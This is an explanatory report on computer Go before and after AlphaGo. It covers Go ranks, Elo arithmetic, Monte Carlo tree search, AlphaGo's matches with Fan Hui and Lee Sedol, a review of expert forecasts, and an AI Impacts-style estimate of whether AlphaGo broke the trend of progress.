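# Forecasts of computer Go before AlphaGo, and the surprise of 2016

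## Computer Go and the two AlphaGo matches

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to play Go, a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. For most of the field's history these programs played poorly, even long after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind (which Google had bought in 2014), beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players ever. Many people in the field had expected such a win to take about ten years longer. Whether the matches broke the trend of progress in computer Go or only defied expectations depends a good deal on how Go players measure strength, how strong programs already were in 2014, and the conditions under which AlphaGo won.

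### The game, its ranks and the Elo formula

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it by filling the last empty point next to its group. The aim is to control more territory than the other player. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly et al., 2012) describes a scoring system in which players get one point for each empty location they control and each stone they have captured. White also receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, because Black moves first.

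Amateur ranks start with the kyu grades, which count down as a player improves, and continue with the dan grades, which count up from 1. Each grade of difference between two amateurs corresponds to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before play begins, so a 2 dan amateur who gets three stones from a 5 dan amateur should win about half the time. Professionals have a separate, more tightly spaced scale from 1 to 9 dan. Fan Hui was a 2 dan professional, a rank far above amateur 2 dan.

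Researchers who compare programs mostly use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected share of wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Turned round, a win rate p implies a rating gap of

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, so p is 0.8 and the odds are 4 to 1. The logarithm of 4 is about 0.602, which makes the gap about 240 points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives the same figure for the match. Five games are weak evidence for this figure, because a player exactly as strong as the opponent would still win at least four of five about 19% of the time. If a player wins every game, the formula divides by zero and gives no finite gap.

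### Why the chess recipe failed

A classical chess program builds a large tree of its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches, mainly by adding up the value of the pieces, and works backward, assuming that each side picks its best option.

The number of move sequences in a full game tree is roughly the number of moves per position raised to the power of the number of moves in a game. Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaGo's developers, gave averages of 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go, and 35 and 80 for chess (2016, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, a blog post with the same title as DeepMind's scientific paper). That makes about 10^360 sequences for Go and 10^123 for chess. Other researchers use somewhat different averages (Gelly and colleagues give about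 200 moves per position for Go and 37 for chess, with longer games), but no plausible count makes an exhaustive search of Go feasible.

Chess cannot be searched exhaustively either, but chess programs can stop early because they can score an unfinished position fairly well. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on the Go program Fuego and wrote about the field in IEEE Spectrum, considered scoring unfinished positions the bigger obstacle in Go. A single stone is worth little by itself. Its value depends on which groups will eventually live or die, and a stone from the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. The best scoring rules that programmers had written by hand judged positions at about the level of a beginner.

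### From beginner to strong amateur

The Go programs of the 1990s were weak. At the 1994 World Computer Go Championship, the winning program, Go Intellect, received a 15-stone handicap against young human players and lost all three games. In 1998 strong players could give programs 25 to 30 stones and still win, a handicap that hardly any human would accept. Just before the methods changed, the best classical programs had reached about 6 kyu, the level of a middling club player, on the internet Go server KGS.

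The change was Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 and used in the program Crazy Stone. It does away with the scoring rule. To judge a position, the program plays many games from there to the end, with largely random moves for both sides, and counts how often each side wins. Meanwhile it grows a tree of the continuations that look promising. Each simulation has four phases:

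1. **Descent.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring moves down the tree until it reaches the tree's edge.
2. **Roll-out.** It plays quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. **Update.** It adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed through on the way down.
4. **Growth.** It adds one new position to the tree.

In the best-known version of the method, the score of a move during descent is W/N + C × √(ln N₀ / N), where N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, W is the number of those that ended in a win, N₀ is the number that have passed through the position, and C is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried. When time runs out, programs normally choose the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest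 winning percentage. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials, for example, is a safer bet than 7 wins in 10.

It is a little surprising that random games say anything useful about a game as strategic as Go. They did, and the programs improved fast. By 2012 the program Zen held a rank of 4 dan on KGS, within the top 5% of ranked human players there. On the small 9-by-9 board that beginners use, Fuego beat a 9 dan professional without a handicap in 2009. On the full board programs still needed extra stones to beat professionals, but they needed fewer of them over time:

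| Year | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8 and 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 5 and 4 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 |

These are single wins, and programs lost handicap games as well, so the table gives a flattering picture of the programs at each date.

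Progress seemed to slow after that. Schaeffer and colleagues noted the slowdown in July 2014, and Schrittwieser later called it a plateau, since no program had improved on the four-stone win. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, describes the field as stagnant for years around strong amateur level. "Stagnant" may be a bit harsh, since Crazy Stone rose from 5 dan on KGS in January 2012 to 6 dan in March 2014. Later in 2014 it played an even five-game match against Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur. Crazy Stone won the first game by a point and a half, but Dickhut won the match. Still, a strong amateur was a suitable opponent for the best program in the world a year before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

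### How AlphaGo chooses a move

DeepMind kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections. Given a board position, the policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value network estimates who will win.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in three stages. It first trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until the network predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%, according to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016). Next, DeepMind used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which versions of the network played each other and the training procedure reinforced the choices that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in 80% of games. Without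 looking ahead, it could also defeat existing programs that built large search trees. Finally, DeepMind had this network play some 30 million games against itself and used positions from them to train the value network to predict the winner.

During a game, AlphaGo uses both networks in the Monte Carlo loop. At each step down the tree, it picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is again the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries a move early if the policy network rates it highly. The bonus shrinks with each try, so Q gradually outweighs it.

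AlphaGo scores a new position at the edge of the tree in two ways. The value network estimates its value, v, and a fast, simple policy plays the game out to a result, z, in what is called a roll-out. The survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives the combined score as (1 − λ)v + λz, where the mixing parameter λ sets the weight of the roll-out. AlphaGo uses this score to update the average values of the moves that led to the position. After many thousands of simulations, it plays the move it has explored most.

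The policy network reduces the number of moves the search has to consider, and the value network reduces how far ahead it has to look. Chess-style search had failed at Go because of these two difficulties. Silver and Hassabis pointed out that Deep Blue examined thousands of times more positions in its chess games than AlphaGo did against Fan.

The policy network that guides AlphaGo's search is the one that imitates humans, even though the self-trained one is a stronger player. The search needs candidate moves to compare, and the imitator worked better at supplying them. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's game programs, gives the probable reason: humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

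None of AlphaGo's techniques was new in 2016. Other programs already used Monte Carlo tree search, and researchers had tried neural networks on Go before. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist not involved in the work, told Scientific American for its report *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* that the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined these techniques.

DeepMind tested a single-machine version of AlphaGo against the leading Go programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen, and it won 494 of 495 games. (The announcement rounds this to 500 games with one loss.) It won most of its games even after giving those programs four handicap stones. A larger version, which spread the search over 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, beat the single-machine version in 77% of games, according to Wikipedia. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 210 Elo points.

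### Fan Hui, October 2015

The larger version played Fan Hui, who had won the European championship three times running, at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. Toby Manning of the British Go Association refereed, after signing a non-disclosure agreement. His report (Manning, in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*) describes two sets of five games. In the formal games, played in the mornings, each player had one hour and then three overtime periods of 30 seconds. The informal games, played in the afternoons, were entirely in overtime.

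AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games, so AlphaGo's overall record for the week was 8–2.

Manning attributes several of the formal losses to serious mistakes by Fan in positions that were going well for him. Fan thought longer time limits would have helped, which is plausible, but he did better in the faster games. AlphaGo also had less time to search in those games, and ten games are too few to separate the effect of shorter time limits on Fan from their effect on AlphaGo.

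DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published the company's paper on AlphaGo. DeepMind also announced AlphaGo's next opponent that day.

### Lee Sedol, March 2016

Lee Sedol was a 9 dan professional from South Korea with 18 international titles, and a much stronger player than Fan. He had once been ranked first in the world, but Ke Jie of China had held that position since late 2014.

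The AlphaGo that Lee faced was also much stronger than the October version, because DeepMind had improved both networks and the search in the intervening five months. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) reports that a final round of automatic tuning alone raised the program's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 66.5%, a gain of about 120 Elo points. In DeepMind's internal tests, the new version could give the old one a handicap of three or four stones and still win more than half the games. However, games between two versions of one program may exaggerate the improvement against a human opponent.

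Sources disagree about what hardware AlphaGo used in Seoul. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* says that it used about as much computing power as it had against Fan, and also cites a report in The Economist of 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. DeepMind, which was in the best position to know, later said that AlphaGo used 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google designed for neural networks.

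The match ran from 9 to 15 March at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, for a prize of one million dollars. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. Both the main time and the overtime periods were twice as long as in Fan's match. AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games, on 9, 10 and 12 March. The professional commentator Michael Redmond thought no human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game.

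Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March. Commentators thought he was behind when he played a wedge in the centre of the board at move 78. AlphaGo answered badly. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo then played a string of very poor moves and resigned after move 180. David Ormerod, who analysed the games for the website Go Game Guru, suspected that the cause was a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. The search spends little effort on moves that look unpromising, so it can miss a narrow sequence that works. That would fit AlphaGo's design, in which a move given a low probability by the policy network gets few simulations at first.

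AlphaGo won the last game on 15 March, after an early mistake of its own, for a final score of 4–1.

### After Seoul

In May 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, still ranked first in the world, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. That October DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself and ran on four tensor processing units. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

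## What was forecast, and how the forecasts compare with the result

Predictions about computer Go can be checked against AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016. Long-range forecasts, made before DeepMind's January 2016 announcement that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, estimated when computers would beat the top players. Match forecasts, made after the announcement, concerned only whether AlphaGo would beat Lee. Later arguments about how surprising AlphaGo was often fail to distinguish between the two.

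Forecasts could also be compared with dates other than March 2016. A forecast that a program would beat a professional without a handicap came true in October 2015, while a forecast about "the world champion", read strictly, could be said to have come true only in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. The choice of date changes the errors by about a year, which is small compared with most of them.

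### Forecasts up to 2012

At the start of the century, pessimism about computer Go was normal. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had won the world checkers title, surveyed game-playing programs in AI Magazine and expected "many decades" of work before any Go program reached world-championship level (Schaeffer, 2001). The best programs of the time were claimed to be 3 kyu, but most experts put them nearer 8 kyu. Monte Carlo tree search appeared five years later.

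Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, was far more hopeful. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu wrote that a world-champion-level machine could be built "within 10 years" by the brute-force search that had worked in chess. The argument had three steps:

1. **Shrink the tree.** Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as another is clearly better, which cuts the effective number of moves per position to about its square root. Null-move pruning drops a line if a player would be doing well even after giving up a turn, and the two together get down to about the fourth root. With 250 moves per position in Go, that is about 4. Chess, with 35, comes to about 6 under alpha-beta alone.
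2. **Reuse local results.** Working out which groups live or die might take 1,000 to 1,000,000 extra positions each time. Most fights in Go stay in one part of the board, so a program could store the answer and use it again elsewhere in the tree.
3. **Buy the rest with hardware.** Hsu expected one chip to run 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, 480 copies of it to give another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chips to give a third. That makes a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

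Hsu's forecast deserves some credit, but less than its date alone suggests. He was right about the timing, since AlphaGo beat Lee nine years later, but wrong about the method. He had also speculated that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans, according to Alan Levinovitz's Wired article *The Mystery of Go* (2014). AlphaGo was a Monte Carlo program, and it examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue. Hsu was also claiming that someone could build such a machine, which is weaker than predicting that someone would. He was organising a student project at Microsoft to test the idea.

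In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend of past results and forecast that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. That date, 2015, was one year too early, but it was the most accurate of the forecasts that named a particular year. Progress slowed after 2012, however, and Yamashita would probably have forecast a later date if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015.

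The best-known failed forecast from this period came from a show of hands in June 2012, at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Thirty-three winners of its Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were due to attend. During a panel, the moderator asked the audience when computers would beat the best humans at Go, working down from 90 years or more in steps of ten. At "less than ten years", only one person was left, and the others laughed. A later post on the discussion site LessWrong presented this as a case of world-leading computer scientists doing worse than blind guessing.

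The poll can't bear that much weight, for several reasons:

- The moderator polled the whole audience. Nobody recorded how the prize winners voted, and many people never raised a hand.
- The question was ambiguous. "Ninety years" could mean "within 90 years" or "about 90 years from now", and some people evidently changed their reading partway, because new hands went up at 50. A fair number of hands were up at "ten years". Anyone who meant "within ten years" was right.
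- Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix and a pioneer of computer chess, had just warned the room against optimism. Thompson recalled a chess championship around 1980 at which everyone else had been too hopeful about when a computer would beat the world champion. (Thompson's own date for chess was 2011, and Deep Blue won in 1997.)
- Counting down from a high number probably pulls the answers upward.

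The audience was still too pessimistic on the whole, although the information for a better guess was available. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a mailing-list post from earlier that year, described the program's climb from 1 dan to 5 dan in three years and gave no reason to expect the climb to stop. But most of the audience did not work on Go, and the one person who guessed correctly cited progress in areas such as the analysis of facial expressions.

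### Forecasts from 2014 until the announcement

In March 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Afterwards Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered. "But I do not like to make predictions." Levinovitz thought even ten years might be too optimistic. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about Go, told Levinovitz it was an open question whether programs would ever win without a handicap.

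The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure that year in the book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that at that rate "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade". The forecast depends on that rate continuing, and the arithmetic is debatable, since closing a gap of four handicap stones at one stone a year would take closer to five years than ten.

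Others who knew the field were more hopeful. By July 2014, Schaeffer found it plausible that a computer would beat the top players "soon", according to the author note to *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, an article by Schaeffer and colleagues in IEEE Spectrum. Ten years earlier, he had thought it would not happen in his lifetime. In early 2015, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take. Bowling said five years at most. At about the same time, according to the game-AI specialist Alex Champandard, experts at a gathering in that field generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

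In a February 2015 forum thread, *Go and AI*, Go players discussed an announcement that Go would be "a solved problem" for AI by about 2016. One player offered to bet "a few grand" against it.

Shortly before AlphaGo, Martin Müller of the Fuego team gave a conference talk titled *Computer Go Research* (2015). His slides quoted a forecast by Simon Lucas, another games researcher, that a program would beat the top humans in less than ten years, then raised the possibility that this would never happen. Müller described the gap to the best players as "still large". The day before the talk, two professionals had beaten the program Zen, even though Zen had four extra stones.

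Müller knew about the new neural networks, including one that predicted expert moves 55.2% of the time, built by a team that included DeepMind researchers. He listed combining such networks with Monte Carlo tree search as an open challenge, along with the lack of a "coordinated effort to build a top program". DeepMind was already making such an effort, and its program beat Fan the same year.

The least accurate forecast that named a definite year came from David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion with an excellent forecasting record. Levy won a £500 bet made in 1968 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and later correctly named 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat a reigning world champion in a match. For Go, Levy had been telling people "2035 or thereabouts". He withdrew this forecast in *The Games Computers Play*, published by HuffPost UK in February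 2016, and explained that he had based it on the difficulty of learning from strong Go players, who often cannot say why one position is better than another. Programmers therefore could not extract the knowledge they needed. This was a real obstacle to writing rules by hand, but AlphaGo learned from positions and results instead of players' explanations. Levy also admitted that he had not foreseen that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would take up the problem.

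| Made | Forecaster | Wording or substance | Implied year | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Schaeffer | "many decades" | 2030s or later | 15 or more years too late |
| 2007 | Hsu | "within 10 years" | by 2017 | correct |
| 2011 | Yamashita | four years, from the trend | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| 2012 | Turing centenary audience | one person for under ten years | mostly 2022 or later, on the usual reading | 6 or more years too late |
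| 2014 | Coulom | "maybe ten years" | 2024 | 8 years too late |
| 2014 | Bostrom | "about a decade", if the trend held | 2024 | 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Bowling | five years at most | by 2020 | correct |
| 2015 | Lucas, quoted by Müller | under ten years | before 2025 | correct |
| Until 2016 | Levy | "2035 or thereabouts" | 2035 | 19 years too late |

The forecasts marked "correct" are all deadlines, which are easier to get right than specific dates because "within ten years" is true even if the event happens a week later. Lucas and Coulom may have held much the same view, with Lucas giving an upper limit and Coulom a best guess. Bowling's forecast is more impressive because his deadline was short.

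Selection bias is also a problem, because this report includes Bowling's answer and Yamashita's extrapolation only because Brundage cited them after the Fan match to argue that the win was less sudden than people thought. Someone looking for pessimistic forecasts could have compiled a different list just as easily.

### Where "a decade early" comes from

Most accounts of AlphaGo say that it arrived a decade ahead of expectations. The most influential version of this claim is in DeepMind's *Nature* paper, where Silver (2016) described beating a professional on the full board without a handicap as a feat "previously believed to be at least a decade away". The paper cites a 2000 article by Schaeffer, a 2002 article by Müller, and Levinovitz's Wired article for this statement.

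The paper's three sources give weaker support than they appear to for its claim that such a win was at least a decade away. The two academic articles were 14 to 16 years old and predated Monte Carlo tree search. A forecast of at least a decade was correct in 2000 or 2002. Their authors may not be independent of each other either, because Schaeffer's 2001 survey cites Müller for its "many decades". The forecast in the third source, a Wired article, is Coulom's "maybe ten years", which he gave after a match although he disliked making predictions. The paper changed this to "at least a decade".

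The sentence in *Nature* is therefore supported by one recent forecast from a named expert. Bostrom's estimate, which DeepMind did not cite, is a second, although it comes from a rough extrapolation. In May 2014, a reader commenting on a blog's extract from the Wired article also guessed ten more years, based on the previous decade's progress, but called the date hard to predict because the budget for Go research was very small. No one seems to have surveyed the field.

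There is still evidence that people held this belief. When *Nature* asked for reactions on the day of the announcement, Toby Manning, the referee of the Fan match, recalled a general feeling among Go players that it would take "another 10 years or so", as Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions from AI researchers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, thought that many experts had not expected it in the next decade. All three were describing other people's expectations as well as their own after hearing the news, and people tend to remember such expectations as clearer than they were. But their accounts agree with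 one another and with Müller's slides from before the announcement. It seems that many people in the field expected a long wait, but that nobody measured how many did or how long they expected it to be.

The claim changed as people repeated it. Google DeepMind describes the win over Lee as "a decade ahead of its time". Hassabis wrote in his tenth-anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), that AlphaGo reached the milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible", but he gave no source. CNA, an American research organisation, wrote in a review of the AI news of 2016 that most experts had expected it to take another 15 to 20 years.

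Coulom's 2014 guess pointed to 2024, which would make AlphaGo eight years early. But the guess cannot establish that AlphaGo was "ahead of its time", which implies that other teams would have needed ten more years.

### Forecasts of the match with Lee

The announcement of January 2016 changed expectations at once. Fan and Manning had both expected Fan to beat AlphaGo. But the people *Nature* asked disagreed about the coming match with Lee. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Schaeffer, who had called a computer win plausible in 2014, would have put money on Lee and compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience. He still thought the program could become good enough to beat Lee "within a year or two". David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead developers, had placed no bet but said DeepMind would be "very disappointed" to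 lose.

The AI researchers who spoke to Conn avoided giving odds. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, noted the gap in strength between Fan and the best players, but also that Fan had won no formal games. He would not predict with confidence that humans would stay ahead for much longer. Bart Selman thought superhuman play was "quite likely" to be within reach.

Lee Sedol doubted that AlphaGo was as strong as he was, according to Hajin Lee. *AI and the Long Game*, a retrospective written almost ten years later, describes him as sure that he would win. His doubt was reasonable given the evidence he had, because the published games were from October and outsiders could not know how much DeepMind had improved the program since.

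Public forecasting sites, by contrast, modestly favoured AlphaGo. On Good Judgment Open, where anyone can register and submit probabilities, the combined forecast for an AlphaGo win was 65% on 8 March, the day before the first game. The figure on Metaculus, a similar site, was 64%. Both had been fairly stable for weeks. These forecasts were better than Schaeffer's or Lee's, although one match is too little evidence to rank forecasters.

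An older Metaculus question shows the effect of the Fan result more clearly. It asked whether a computer would beat a top human player at any time in 2016. Before the announcement the median forecast was about 30%, and afterwards it jumped to 90%. In odds, that is a move from 7 to 3 against to 9 to 1 in favour, a factor of 21. (The 90% is compatible with 64% for the match, since AlphaGo could have lost in March and won later in the year.)

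The earlier 30% isn't a clean record of what people expected without inside information, because Hassabis had hinted at a breakthrough by the time Metaculus opened the question. Someone who expected to wait ten years would also be unlikely to give a 30% chance to a single year. But a forecaster could think a win was fairly close and still give it a low chance in a particular year.

### The dispute over the 20% figure

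In a 2021 debate about the pace of AI progress, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. Superforecasters are people with top records in the Good Judgment forecasting tournaments. Yudkowsky had bet on their side and lost, and he changed his mind afterwards.

A commenter on LessWrong checked the statement against the public record, found the 65% and 64% figures, and flagged it as false. The commenter added that if the superforecasters had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, the episode should slightly raise people's trust in superforecasters.

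Yudkowsky replied that neither site was restricted to superforecasters, who he recalled had been in the range of 20%. As an example, he linked to a comment by one of them on Good Judgment Open, which he had "a potentially false memory" of having read at the time. He granted that his memory was not great in general, but said he would be surprised to have got this so wrong, because he had bet on the match himself and advised others to do so.

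The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant a subset of forecasters, and checked the distribution of forecasts on Metaculus again. A relatively large group had put AlphaGo's chance at 20%, but more than 80% of the forecasters had put it higher. Another participant suggested that Yudkowsky was thinking of the older Metaculus question, where forecasts were low before the news of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. That fits badly with Yudkowsky's account, which was about February 2016, after the win was announced.

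The exchange did not settle the matter. One superforecaster's comment shows that somebody held the view, but it doesn't represent the group, and no one produced a combined figure for superforecasters alone. Still, the distinction Yudkowsky drew is real, and the crowd's 65% doesn't refute him. His bet is better evidence of his own expectations than of anyone else's. Even if the 20% figure is accurate, the result is only modest evidence against that forecast, because a forecaster at 64% gave the actual outcome only 3.2 times the probability that a forecaster at 20% did.

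When forecasts changed matters for deciding what surprised the forecasters, although one participant argued that it hardly did, since they had made a large jump whether Fan's match or Lee's caused it. Long-range expectations changed in January, when DeepMind revealed a program that had already beaten Fan, a professional, 5–0. Levy gave up the 2035 forecast a month before Lee's first game against AlphaGo. By March the crowd on both sites thought AlphaGo would probably win, and the result mainly shocked those who, like Lee and Yudkowsky, had expected Lee to win.

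## Whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity

The forecasts alone can't show whether AlphaGo broke the trend of progress in computer Go, because a program can follow the trend and still surprise people who hadn't extrapolated it. Settling the question requires a measure of playing strength, a rate of improvement before 2015, and a rule for how big a jump has to be to count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has worked out such a rule and applied it to dozens of technological trends, though not to Go.

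### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020, measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. The researcher picks a metric, collects past values, estimates the yearly rate of progress before the new value, and calculates

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value.

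AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that had been gaining two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress, and large if it equals more than that. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher also judges that the new point departs clearly from a well-formed trend. A point far above a line through sparse or noisy data doesn't qualify as robust.

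The result depends heavily on how the researcher sets the past rate. AI Impacts takes the average progress between the first and last data points of a chosen period and usually assumes linear or exponential growth. When growth speeds up, the group starts a new trend at the third point, so that one jump doesn't immediately raise expectations for the next. It gives no matching rule for a slowdown. Subtracting the elapsed years also matters for Go, because a field that stalls and then makes all the missing progress at once has no discontinuity by this measure.

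By 2020 AI Impacts had examined 38 trends, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Twenty of them had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Only ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, produced a jump that was both large and robust. Neither of the two AI trends had a ten-year jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose without one from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, also fell short of ten years, although that comparison rests on only two earlier years of contest results.

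### What AI Impacts has published on Go

AI Impacts did intend to look at Go. Its list of promising research projects includes an entry, quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, on collecting data about suspected discontinuities. The entry calls recent Go AI "particularly important" and proposes measuring the jump in Elo rating, adjusted for hardware.

No such study followed. The 2020 investigation has no case study of Go. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020), which covers suggestions the group had looked into only partly or not at all, has no entry on Go either. In December 2025 the AI Impacts wiki still listed a page on chess among its historical trends but none on Go.

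AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) comes closest to discussing this question. It reviews arguments for expecting a sudden jump in progress toward human-level AI, one of which concerns AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm. AI Impacts had heard people call AlphaZero a discontinuity, at least in the ability to play several games with one system, but had not investigated the claim. It answered that people might not have put much effort into improving on this metric, and that one jump among many areas of AI wouldn't change expectations much.

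*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Katja Grace, a primary author of the discontinuity investigation, put the start before 1987, based on informed guesses about early programs, and the end in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. The choice of 2017 is cautious. Grace noted that the win over Ke did not prove AlphaGo was the better player, but a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. If the earlier version could beat Ke in more than 11% of games, the later one would beat him in more than half.

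A span of 30 years doesn't show how evenly progress was spread over it, so this AI Impacts page can't be used to tell whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity. AI Impacts hasn't published a verdict either way.

### The rate before AlphaGo

The past rate of progress, at least, is fairly well documented. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected the available data on Go programs and concluded that they had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Grace wrote this more than two years before AlphaGo, so the figure can't have been chosen to make AlphaGo look sudden or gradual.

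The quality of the data varies. For the 1980s it consists mostly of educated guesses, since programs seldom played in tournaments against people. The 1990s have the Ing Challenge, in which the year's best program played strong young players for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. Progress there came to a little under one stone a year, in jumps. In one year the record went from 17 stones to 13, and during another stretch of three years it didn't move. (The prizes went down in steps of two stones, which makes the record look jumpier than the programs were.)

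Ratings from the KGS server, where programs played large numbers of people, are available from 2005. Zen19, a version of Zen whose ratings there start in 2009, gained close to one dan a year. *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (yoyoma, 2010), a Go forum post from August 2010, reported that Zen19 was the first program to hold a 3 dan rating for at least 20 games. It had also been the first to hold 1 dan and 2 dan.

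Grace thought faster hardware could account for around half of the progress in Go. In the tests she cites, doubling computation added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) later found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points in Go, and estimated the average gain since the 1970s at 84 points a year.

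A LessWrong commenter, replying to the post about the Turing centenary poll, worked out what this trend implied as of 2012. Zen19 was 5 dan in June 2012. The best professionals were less than five stones stronger, because professional grades lie so close together, and Zen's win against Takemiya Masaki that March with a four-stone handicap fitted that estimate. At one stone a year, Zen would catch up in about five years, in 2017. The commenter allowed for an error of one or two stones.

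AlphaGo beat Lee three years and nine months after that starting point, a little over a year earlier than the calculation predicted. The commenter did the calculation after the match, when it is easy to choose inputs that fit the result, but Grace's rate and Zen's rating were both available beforehand. Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation had also given a similar date. Another participant remembered the trend differently and thought that extending it in a straight line would have given a date about five years after AlphaGo's win.

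### An estimate in Elo points

The estimate below is this report's own and uses AI Impacts' formula with the ratings in DeepMind's *Nature* paper. Those ratings are 2,890 points for the single-machine AlphaGo, 3,140 for the distributed version that played Fan, and 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program. In the paper, 230 points correspond to roughly one amateur dan on KGS.

Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan in March 2014, 19 months before the Fan match. The distributed version of AlphaGo was 1,211 points, or 5.3 dan, stronger than Crazy Stone. At one dan a year, that is 5.3 years of progress, and subtracting the 1.6 years that had passed leaves a discontinuity of 3.7 years. The same calculation gives 2.6 years for the single-machine version.

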